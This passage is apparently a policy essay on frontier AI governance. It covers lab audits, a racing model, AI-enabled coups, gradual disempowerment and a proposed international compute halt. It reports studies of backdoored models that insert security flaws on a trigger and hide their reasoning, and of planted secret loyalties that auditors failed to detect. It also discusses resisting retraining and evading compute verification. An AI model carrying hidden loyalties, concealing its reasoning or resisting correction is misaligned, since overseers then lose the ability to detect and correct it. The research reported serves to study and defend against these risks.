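The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's authority, though. Bank examiners work for the state and have access by law, whereas METR relies on an agreement with the company it examines and has no power to stop a training run. The agreement also sets the scope, so an assessor whom OpenAI has asked to study monitoring may have no right to look at security, however worrying it seems.

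There are also few assessors, and METR now works inside both companies. If its methods fail to detect a danger, both companies could miss it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, a question the Accord does not settle. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so she stands to gain from an accreditation scheme. Her question is still fair, because an auditor chosen by a company and working to standards the industry wrote has some reason not to be the strictest available.

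### Why audits do not slow the race in Gan's model

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), by the economist Li Gan, applies a mathematical model of racing to the Accord. It finds that a great deal of danger would remain even if the audits worked well and persuaded companies to put far more effort into safety.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical labs each use a fixed 5% of their computing power for safety research and divide the rest between capability research and customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds, and a lab that is a year ahead of a rival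 is 2.5 times as likely to win as that rival.

Each lab has to decide how fast to go. Let V be the danger that the industry avoids if all the labs take one month longer, expressed as a reduction in the total hazard. A lab that slows down alone avoids only its own share of this, V/N, where N is the number of labs. Waiting also costs it something. It receives its profits a month later, which matters at a discount rate r, and it loses some of its chance at the prize. The lab is willing to wait only if

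V/N ≥ r + κπ(N − 1)/N

Here κ measures how much arriving early improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.25% + 2.5%, or 2.75%. V must be at least three times that, or 8.25%, before a lab will wait another month.

If one rule binds all three labs, they slow down together and the industry avoids the whole of V. No lab falls behind, so the prize no longer affects the decision, and waiting another month is worthwhile whenever V is at least 0.25%. A racing lab therefore demands 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay.

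The 33-fold difference greatly affects both speed and risk. Racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximizes the labs' joint profits, they take 69 months and the chance is about 6%. That rule cuts capability research from 50% of computing power to 0.06%, and the labs finish at all only because their computing power keeps doubling every six months.

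An audit changes none of the terms in the inequality. It doesn't shrink the prize or give a lab credit for the danger its rivals avoid, so labs have as much reason to hurry as before. In the model, audits can reduce the danger only by increasing the amount or quality of safety work. Gan tests this by requiring every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%.

| Policy in the model | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
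|---|---|---|
| Race, with 5% spent on safety | 50% | 75.0% |
| One lab slows to the common-rule level alone | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at its rivals | 57% |
| Race, with 25% spent on safety | 75% | 53.6% |
| Common rule that delays the finish by at most a year | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 5.8% |

Quintupling the safety budget helps, but the labs respond by racing harder, a form of risk compensation that also appears in other race models. Gan measures the effect more directly by making safety research 25% more productive. This would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to their old speed, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Combining the common rule with 25% safety spending brings the chance down to 4.1%, with nearly all of the reduction coming from the rule. Even a shared delay of one year reduces the risk more than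 the larger safety budget alone.

These numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose the value of κ that makes the labs race at exactly that speed. The 69 months and the 5.8% are the model's results for those inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes the labs choose the assumed speed.

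Another weakness is that the model ignores the money labs earn during the race. In the race with 25% spent on safety, this lets labs put the other 75% into capability research and leave nothing for customers. A real company that stopped serving customers would soon be unable to pay for its chips, so the model probably exaggerates how much labs could speed up in response to a safety rule. The model also doesn't measure how well audits catch particular failures, such as a hole in a sandbox. The argument that audits leave the prize for speed intact doesn't depend on any of these numbers, and it is the more useful part of the paper.

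Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center makes a similar criticism of the Accord without the mathematics. He wants legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the "race dynamics" that lead developers to make unsafe decisions. However, competitors who agree to slow down together may break competition law, and even the Accord's plan for companies to meet regularly and set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

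### Why openness slows the race for Gan and speeds it up for Bostrom

In the model, a policy of every lab immediately publishing all its capability findings also slows the labs as much as a common rule does. All three labs then work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead and there is no reward for hurrying. Each lab's research adds to the shared danger in the same proportion as it brings forward their shared finish date, so a lab that weighs the two makes the same choice as the industry would.

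Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that openness makes a race closer and leaves less time for safety work. He and Gan describe different degrees of openness. Bostrom's developers share their algorithms but still build separate systems, so a little extra effort might put any of them ahead, which cannot happen in Gan's ideal case. Labs race because they have a chance of gaining a lead, and they still have that chance when leads are small.

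In practice, openness looks more like Bostrom's version. Companies publish late, which gives them a head start, and they keep some research private. Openness also lets in new competitors, but Gan holds the number of labs at three. With separate frontiers, adding a fourth lab to the model raises capability research from 50% to 95% of computing power, the most the safety budget allows. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published findings.

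The transparency that SB 53 and similar laws require would not have this effect in any case. A safety framework or an incident report describes how a company manages danger without giving rivals the discoveries that put the company ahead.

### Transparency as preparation for stricter rules

Defenders of these laws can accept most of this, but they reply that governments do not yet know enough to write stricter rules and will learn through transparency. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put SB 53 into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in a policy that does not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets developers design their own precautions, since they have most of the expertise, but makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the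 means to check it.

On this view, the laws partly serve to train regulators. Officials learn from incident reports which failures happen and how often. Published frameworks give auditors specific claims to test, and compulsory audits create steady work for people who learn to do them. States could also pool what they learn. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sending confidential safety reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

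Gan's results strengthen this reply. His common rule allows each lab to use 0.06% of its computing power for capability research. A lab that secretly used 1% would have about 17 times its allowance and would advance about four times as fast as its rivals, because research in Gan's model speeds up with the square root of computing power. To catch it, an inspector would have to notice that one chip in a hundred was doing the wrong kind of work. Only people with long experience of looking inside these companies could enforce such a rule, and they would get that experience from audits. The same is true of gentler limits, such as the waiting period Amodei has proposed between finishing a model and using it to build the next.

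Singer and colleagues say SB 53 is not enough. They say California needs better evaluators and fuller reports of serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The relevant expertise is also scarce. Since working on their report, one author has moved to the state office that receives the incident reports and another to Anthropic.

The reply's weak point is timing. In Gan's scenario, progress accelerates, so three quarters of the danger comes in the last three of the 18 months. An annual audit on a date unrelated to what the models can do has only a one in four chance of falling in those months. The Illinois audits do not begin until 2028. Assessors who are on site every day would cope better with progress that fast. So would a rule that triggers an audit when a model reaches a certain level of ability, but that rule needs a reliable measure of ability.

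## Obedient systems: seizures of power and gradual loss of human influence

Most tests of AI systems look for behaviour that nobody asked for. They would miss two catastrophes that researchers have described, because every AI system in them does what its operator wants. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a few people could use obedient AI to take over a country. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without anyone seizing power.

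Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment, which helps to show what is missing in both cases. Direct alignment concerns whether an AI system accomplishes its operator's goals. This is roughly the control problem, with the operator in place of the designer. Social alignment concerns the system's effects on larger groups, including people who had no part in the decision to use it. It usually fails because something that is good for one person or company is bad for the group, so Korinek and Balwit look to governance. They want governments to enforce existing norms on developers and operators, and they want new norms for the AI systems themselves.

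### Why rulers have needed other people

Rulers have always depended on other people. They need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out decisions, and engineers to keep the electricity on. A coup fails if enough of them refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Crowds gathered, many soldiers avoided using force, and lawmakers voted against the decree within about three hours.

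Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could do these people's jobs, so a ruler would no longer need their consent. Suppose a plot needs the help of 100 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.6%. If AI systems do 95 of the jobs, that chance rises to 77%.

The AI systems could also refuse, if their developer had trained them to. But copies of one model tend to make the same decision, so 95 copies are closer to one independent chance of refusal than to 95. Even a model with a 90% chance of recognising the plot and refusing would be a weaker check than the 100 people, who together would stop the plot more than 99% of the time.

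Davidson and colleagues worry most about AI armies. A head of state could push for drones and robots that obey the leader over the law, and competition with other countries could lead the military to deploy them before adding safeguards. Even without an AI army, an elected leader could use loyal AI systems in the civil service to monitor opponents, censor critics and spread propaganda, and could remove the checks on the office one at a time. After a takeover, strikes would achieve little because AI could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could also use AI to replace the supporters who had helped, which would remove a common way for dictatorships to end.

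This kind of coup can work only if the control problem is at least partly solved. In Carlsmith's example of the dictator with an AI general, the dictator succeeds only if the general obeys and hands back the army. Better control methods therefore make the plan safer for the plotter. A plotter who goes ahead without them may put an uncontrolled AI in charge of an army, and the AI could take over the government instead.

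### Hidden loyalties

An openly loyal army gives other people some warning, but Davidson and colleagues also consider systems that seem to serve the public while secretly advancing one person's interests. They think the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to create such systems, especially once AI has replaced most of the companies' researchers. A chief executive could tell the AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to their successors until systems with the same loyalty were running in ministries and armed forces, without any other human having to know.

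Researchers have already built simpler versions. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, describe a 2024 experiment in which models wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the trigger failed, and the models learned to hide their reasoning. In another experiment, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. Only auditors with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. A team that could only question the model failed, and most outside auditors have no more access than that.

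In a later experiment that came closer to personal loyalty, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained open-weight Qwen models to favour a particular person or group under narrow conditions. Auditors with realistic access, who could only question the models, could not tell them from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly about the loyalty never revealed it, even when the auditors knew its general form.

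A model can also favour someone without anyone planning it. Grok, the publicly available model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, a case mentioned in the 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. xAI said it had not intended this. Users noticed because Grok showed them its searches, which a model with a deliberately secret loyalty would not do.

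*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, from the research organisation Forethought, classifies secret loyalties in AI models by how many situations activate them and how much the model may then do. Activation can range from a single narrow trigger to the model's continuous judgement of its circumstances, and the response from one fixed action to anything the model thinks will help. A plotter would gain most from a model with broad scope on both measures. But building one is a difficult control problem, because the model must correctly judge what the plotter wants in situations that nobody trained it for. Forethought wants researchers to build test cases across the whole range, try existing defences on them, and find out whether interpretability can detect the loyalties and whether they can then be removed.

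The auditor also has to want to find the loyalty. Dillingham and colleagues point out that every US institution now able to evaluate frontier models belongs to the executive branch. These agencies have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign government, but no incentive to look for loyalty to the executive itself. The executive also controls contracts, chip export licences and competition cases that matter greatly to developers, so a company might bias its model to please officials without being asked. Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team with legal authority to test the models the government uses. They suggest that independent researchers test the commercial versions until then, since many officials use the same models as everyone else.

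### Sole access to the most capable systems

A few executives or officials might also keep the most capable systems for themselves. Davidson and colleagues suggest that such systems could plan political strategy, design weapons without human engineers who might alert the public, or hack military robots the state had already deployed. The plotters might not need to control a whole army. Some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the other forces stayed out.

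The gaps between leading developers are currently small, which makes it harder for one group to gain this kind of advantage. But Davidson and colleagues expect that a developer whose AI can automate AI research might quickly pull far ahead. Its leaders could then restrict access to the AI even within the company, citing security.

Bostrom wanted a careful developer to have a lead so that it could do safety work, but that lead could also give the developer's leaders more power than anyone else could check. A long lead is therefore much safer if outsiders can see how the developer uses it. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several independent groups access to the best systems. This differs from publishing the systems' weights, which could put destructive technology in many hands.

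### Which safeguards need technical work

The table sets out the main safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose, with the technical and institutional work each would involve.

| Safeguard | What researchers still have to work out | What institutions have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Train models to refuse to help with a coup | How a model can recognise a plot when each separate task looks harmless | Decide which ways of gaining power are illegitimate |
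| Audit models for hidden loyalties | How to find a loyalty without knowing whom it favours | Give auditors the weights and training data, and keep them independent of anyone they might expose |
| Secure models against the developer's own leaders | How to record every training run in a log that nobody can erase | Require several people to approve important changes |
| Share access to the best systems, and information about them | Very little | Choose who gets access, and stop leaders from keeping the best systems for themselves |
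| Buy military AI from several suppliers, and limit how much of it one person commands | How a weapon can check that an order is lawful and comes from the right person | Put the limits into law and enforce them against the head of state |

Governments could require shared access now, since it needs almost no new science. The other safeguards depend more on control research, which can help either side because the same training methods can make a model loyal to the law or to one person. If developers learn to make models thoroughly obedient before auditors learn to tell whom the models obey, plotters will benefit first. The position paper on secret loyalties similarly argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with loyalties that a developer states openly, but that secret ones are designed to escape such scrutiny and need technical solutions.

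Davidson and colleagues want the safeguards in place before AI can help much with a coup. Agreement should also be easier to reach before then, because nobody yet knows who will have the advantage, and most people would like protection in case someone else has it.

### Who directs the leading developers

Very few people have formal control of the leading developers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company's sale of shares to the public, describes two centres of power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board and can remove the directors it chose. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. A company set up by the seven co-founders owns a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

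Public shareholders hold the other 49.9%, so they generally cannot change the result of any vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders would keep their say over the special share even if they gave away 98% of their ordinary shares. A majority of the founders decides how to vote it, so four can decide while all seven remain, and two could if only three were left. If no majority agrees, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

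In October the trust had one empty seat and four members: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence Claude mainly through the directors they choose. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

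Power is more concentrated at Meta than at Anthropic. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds about 60% of the votes, according to the share-trading platform Webull, so he can outvote all the other shareholders combined. Anthropic's founders have to agree among themselves, and they do not choose most of the directors.

A coup would depend more on who can retrain an AI model, switch off its monitoring or give it secret orders than on who holds the share votes to replace a company's leaders. A chief executive with that access would be more dangerous than a majority shareholder without it. Anthropic has recommended that the whole industry guard against malicious chief executives, but it has not committed to doing so alone.

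### What developers tell their models about seizing power

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude absolutely forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. The reasoning is close to that of Davidson and colleagues. Seizures of power have usually needed many people to cooperate, so Anthropic wants Claude to refuse as a soldier or official might, even if Anthropic asks. Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

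The late 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec*, was more general. It ruled out using OpenAI's models for mass surveillance, to undermine human autonomy or to erode participation in civic processes.

Both companies can change these rules, and Anthropic said it expected to revise its constitution. It also said the document covered only its general-purpose models and that some specialised models did not fully fit it. Outsiders could object if a company publicly deleted the rule against seizing power, but they might never learn that it had secretly decided to train a model differently.

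A developer could try to protect the rule by training the model to resist its removal, but resisting retraining is a classic failure of control, and the model would resist the correction of a mistaken rule just as strongly. Under Anthropic's compromise, Claude is supposed to stop helping if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen it or is training it without authority, but not to deceive or sabotage anyone, or to resist retraining or shutdown. Someone who had taken over the company could therefore try to train the refusal away. The best protection against this is to make it impossible for one person to start such a training run unnoticed, which depends on the company's security and internal rules.

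### Reasons to doubt the coup scenario

For this scenario to happen, AI must become able to do the work of soldiers or officials, a state must adopt it widely, one group must gain command of it, the safeguards must fail, and the group must decide to act. If each step had a one in three chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be 1 in 243. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because people and procedures take a long time to change. This is a general reason to doubt the early steps, and armies are among the most cautious organisations. Several competing developers would also be watching one another.

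These are good reasons to think that a coup is unlikely in any particular country and year, but the risk adds up across many countries and years. Someone who wants power can also work on several of the steps at once. A president, for example, might order the army to adopt AI, choose its supplier and dismiss the inspectors. Reliability may matter less to a usurper than to a hospital, since a force that makes many mistakes can still frighten people. An elected leader could also use AI to weaken courts and opponents gradually, which requires office software rather than robots.

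### How people lose influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues begin with two reasons that large institutions serve people. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the institutions need people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, though it is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

In the US, wages and other pay for work have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because their work is useful. If AI does the work, most of that money will go elsewhere unless governments redistribute it.

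States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and everyday compliance with the law. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. Oil-rich states, which need little tax from their citizens, tend to be less responsive to those citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could be in a similar position. Human officials and police can also refuse an unjust order, and the risk of revolt restrains even dictators.

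Culture has depended on people because ideas could spread only through human minds. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now create and pass on ideas as well. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, the articles became training data, and later models from other companies could imitate the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could reproduce it easily.

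### Why competition is enough

People can lose this influence even if every AI system obeys. A company that insists on human managers will lose customers to one with faster and cheaper AI managers. A country that relies on human soldiers and officials may fall behind one that does not. Young people have less reason to train for a job that AI may soon do, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people and more reason to automate. Better control methods would speed this up. Kulveit and colleagues list controllability among the reasons governments will want AI, since a well-controlled system takes no bribes, builds no power base and never objects on grounds of conscience.

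Suppose that 100 companies are each considering whether to replace their staff with AI. A company that does so gains 10 units of profit but weakens public institutions that all 100 companies rely on, which costs each of them 0.3 units. Replacing its staff therefore leaves a company 9.7 units better off, whatever the others do. But if all 100 do it, each gains 10 units and loses 30, so each ends up 20 units worse off. An AI adviser that faithfully served one company's interests would correctly recommend replacement. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, all 100 advisers are directly aligned, but their combined effect is not socially aligned.

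People might not notice the loss, because they could be getting richer. Suppose that households do 95% of the spending in an economy, and AI-run businesses do the other 5%, to fund their own expansion. If households increase their spending by 3% a year and the businesses increase theirs by 30%, then after 20 years households spend 81% more than they did at the start but account for only 15% of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs, for example because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

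Institutions that might correct one another can also spread the loss of human influence. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on their taxes, which would shift power from citizens to the state. If the state also regulated AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it would gain influence over what they think.

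Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the loss of human influence, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and what share of GDP goes to AI. They also discuss compulsory human oversight, limits on what AI may own, and taxes on AI revenue. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies gain more by evading a rule the more it costs them, and countries that adopt it alone will fall behind. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment".

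### Reasons to doubt gradual disempowerment

The most obvious objection is that AI businesses have owners. If the AI systems do what their owners want, the profits belong to people, who can spend them on human purposes. If only a few people owned the businesses, most people would still have little influence, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control.

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that owners would keep control. AI may act too fast, and on too large a scale, for owners to oversee it, and owners who insist on understanding each decision may lose out to those who do not. Owning capital also failed to protect the English landed aristocracy, a ruling class that started the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. These reasons make it plausible that owners' control would weaken, but they do not show that it would disappear. An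 owner who cannot follow each decision can still sell the business or demand a dividend, as shareholders do now.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Interruptions are quite likely. Workers who lose their jobs still have votes for a time, and an economic crisis or a war could change policy within months. Kulveit and colleagues do not deny that people can intervene, but they think that growing prosperity could hide the danger and that people will have less power to resist the longer they wait.

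Estimates of the risk vary widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who sees an additional 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand over the Earth to AI in a way that leads to its extinction. This is one person's judgement about a process with no precedent. The claim that people could lose a great deal of influence is much better supported than the claim that this would end in extinction.

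### Whether aligned AI would repair governance

Someone who believes that solving the control problem would be enough can reply that both scenarios leave out the most useful thing aligned AI could do, which is to advise people and negotiate for them. Suppose everyone has an honest AI adviser more capable than any human expert. It would warn soldiers and judges of a plot while they could still stop it. It would tell voters which small changes were costing them influence, and which election or contract mattered most. It could also negotiate on behalf of millions of people who have no time to do so, and find terms that every side preferred to conflict. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend similar tools, including AI delegates that represent people's interests, better forecasting, and systems that help groups cooperate and bargain.

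How well this works depends on whose AI it is. *Alignment is not enough*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical company, Onus, that has built an aligned AI with general human-level ability. Onus could ask the AI to design a legitimate body to take charge of it, but the public already distrusts technology companies and would have reason to suspect a plan from Onus and its AI. An obedient adviser will also help a user who is planning a coup. Even if everyone has an adviser, companies and governments will probably have better ones than ordinary citizens. Bargaining also depends on what each side has to offer, so even an excellent negotiator can give only limited help to people whose work nobody needs any more.

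The essay also predicts that governments, rival companies and criminals would all try to get hold of Onus's AI, and that another developer might have its own within months. Holding off a government might require force or the threat of it, which would be illegitimate and would make the next use of force easier to justify. The essay therefore recommends designing the new body before the AI exists. It suggests, among other options, a council of major states that each hold part of a secret key, so that the AI runs only when all of them agree. By the essay's reasoning, the problem would be less urgent if one company were several years ahead, or far enough ahead to allow time to set up such a body, but current leads are far shorter.

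Advice also helps only if the leader follows it. In the essay's story, Onus's leader asks the AI for cures to the deadliest diseases, then finds that health systems are too slow to adopt them. The leader has the AI pressure officials into reforms, then gets involved in politics to reduce inequality, and ends up remaking much of the world. Each step seems kind, and the leader never wants to be told to stop. The AI could be a wise moral adviser, but according to the essay, companies are unlikely to build one because they tend to train chatbots to avoid taking sides on contested moral questions.

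People who want to follow good advice may still need help to do so. In the example of the 100 companies, the advisers could show that each company would be 20 units better off if none replaced its staff than if all did. They could draft an agreement and persuade every company to sign it, but a company that broke it would still gain 9.7 units. The signatories would therefore need a way to detect violations and an authority able to punish them. Aligned AI could do much of the monitoring, but the authority would have to come from governments that still answered to people. The repair therefore has to start before either scenario has gone very far.

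## An international halt: agreement without a control solution

A halt to the development of superintelligence would not require a solution to the control problem, and it would give researchers time to find one. The most complete draft of an international halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has 15 articles with a commentary on each. MIRI published a shorter version, *Summary*, in May 2026. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium modelled partly on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

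Scher and colleagues want the halt to cover the whole world because a smaller one would gain little time. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without making other countries pause, the next competitor would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. They accept that neither government is worried enough to sign such an agreement now.

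### What the agreement would forbid

The main limit is on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from exemptions for purposes such as safety evaluations and medical technology |
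| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 | Banned |

The ban starts slightly below the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weight model of 2025. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computing goes into it, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Better science for predicting them would allow a more precise rule.

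Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in registered facilities. They could still own the chips and use them remotely. The number 16 follows from the training limits. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they need a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. A small company could therefore experiment without permission but could not easily train a banned model in secret.

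The agreement would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and work on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical.

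An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the system by consensus and oversee a technical body. Violators would first face sanctions and visa bans, then cyberattacks, chip seizures or, as a last resort, military strikes. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

Under these rules, inspecting a suspicious site requires the Council's consensus, so either founding member could veto an inspection of its own territory, where the rules matter most. The other would then have to rely on its spies and the threat of acting alone.

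### How ready the verification methods are

Inspectors have to find the chips, establish what the chips are doing, and check that nobody is doing banned research. The table gives Scher and colleagues' 2025 assessment of the state of each task.

| Task | Main methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Find large data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, sales records | Usable now. A site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. |
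| Find small clusters | Compulsory reporting, sales records, informants | Uncertain at 1,000 chips and possibly quite difficult below 100 |
| Track new chips | Monitoring of factories and sales | Feasible, because a few companies dominate production, though China is building its own supply chain |
| Tell training from ordinary use, with inspectors on site | Cameras, power and network measurements, limits on connections between chips | Feasible with the training methods of 2025 |
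| Tell training from ordinary use remotely | Tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips | Two to five years of development to withstand a state that cheats covertly, and then more time to fit them |
| Check that existing models are not doing banned research | Monitoring of what users ask models to do | Difficulty unknown, and likely to rise as models improve |
| Check that people are not doing banned research | Interviews, informants, intelligence | Likely to catch large projects, but a few researchers with ordinary computers could escape notice |

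Large data centres are easy to detect by their power use. One H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling, whereas 16 draw only 11 kilowatts. The draft gives countries 120 days to register every covered cluster, but according to its appendix, finding the smallest ones is expected to take two years.

That delay matters because many chips are already missing from official records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Someone with 1,000 of them at a hidden site could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in 12 days.

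Inspectors inside a data centre have several ways to prevent or detect training. Chips that train a large model together must exchange far more data than chips that only run one, so slow cables between chips can prevent training while still allowing models to run. Operators could also declare what each chip has computed, and inspectors could rerun a random sample to see whether the results match. If 1% of the declarations were false, rerunning 300 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. The check works only if the operator has declared all its chips.

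The draft requires owners to switch the chips off where inspectors cannot get enough assurance. While verification technology remains unfinished, people would therefore lose AI services they already use.

Monitoring how existing models are used is the least developed method, but it has become more important since the draft appeared. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was enough to police training, because running existing models did not obviously help much with creating superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that coding agents are now so important in AI engineering that AI may already have begun to speed up its own development. Anthropic's difficulty in ruling out that its models could replace a junior researcher also suggests this. A halt that began now might have to check what people ask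 existing models to do, which is more intrusive than counting chips.

### Why a fixed cap loosens

Under a fixed cap on compute, people can still build more capable systems over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If efficiency improves g-fold each year, a training run after t years achieves what would have taken g^t times as much compute at the start.

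Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that g is about 3. The limit for unmonitored training is a hundredth of the ban's threshold, so an unmonitored run catches up with today's banned runs when 3^t = 100. That gives

t = ln 100 / ln 3 = 4.2 years

By then, anyone with 16 H100s could do in a week, without telling anyone, what the agreement had originally banned. The table shows how much this depends on the rate.

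| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until an unmonitored run matches today's ban | Size of run, in today's terms, that the ban would allow after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 6 × 10^28 |
| 1.5-fold | 11 | 6 × 10^25 |
| 1.1-fold | 48 | 2.6 × 10^24 |

The technical body could respond by lowering the limits every year. But if it cut the 16-chip allowance to a third of its size each year, the allowance would fall below a single H100 in about two and a half years, and soon afterwards inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues consider such monitoring morally undesirable even if it were possible. This is their main reason for restricting research, a step they say is "normally a bad idea".

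Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. One secret discovery of that size would use up much of the safety margin with little warning. The threefold estimate may also be out of date if AI systems now speed up the research. At a tenfold rate, the margin would last only two years.

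### Safety research under a halt

Researchers could still do plenty of safety work during a halt, such as studying existing models, looking for hidden goals in them and testing ways to monitor them. But it is unclear whether this work would prepare anyone for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect much tougher alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of ability, where humanity could not recover from a failure. Under the cap, researchers might never see those problems. To study them directly, they would need an exemption to build a system more like the ones the halt is meant to prevent.

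The research limits could also unintentionally restrict safety work. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful too. Under the draft, researchers could not use a new method in a run above 10^22 operations until the technical body had added it to the approved list. Officials would therefore need to judge whether the method mainly improved control or ability, which researchers themselves often disagree about.

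Some developers hope to use advanced AI to do the safety research, which might make a short pause sufficient. Scher and colleagues doubt this because early general AI might not be clever enough to solve the control problem quickly, and a cleverer system might be too dangerous to trust with the work. They therefore want an agreement that could last for decades, even if leaders later decide that a shorter one is enough.

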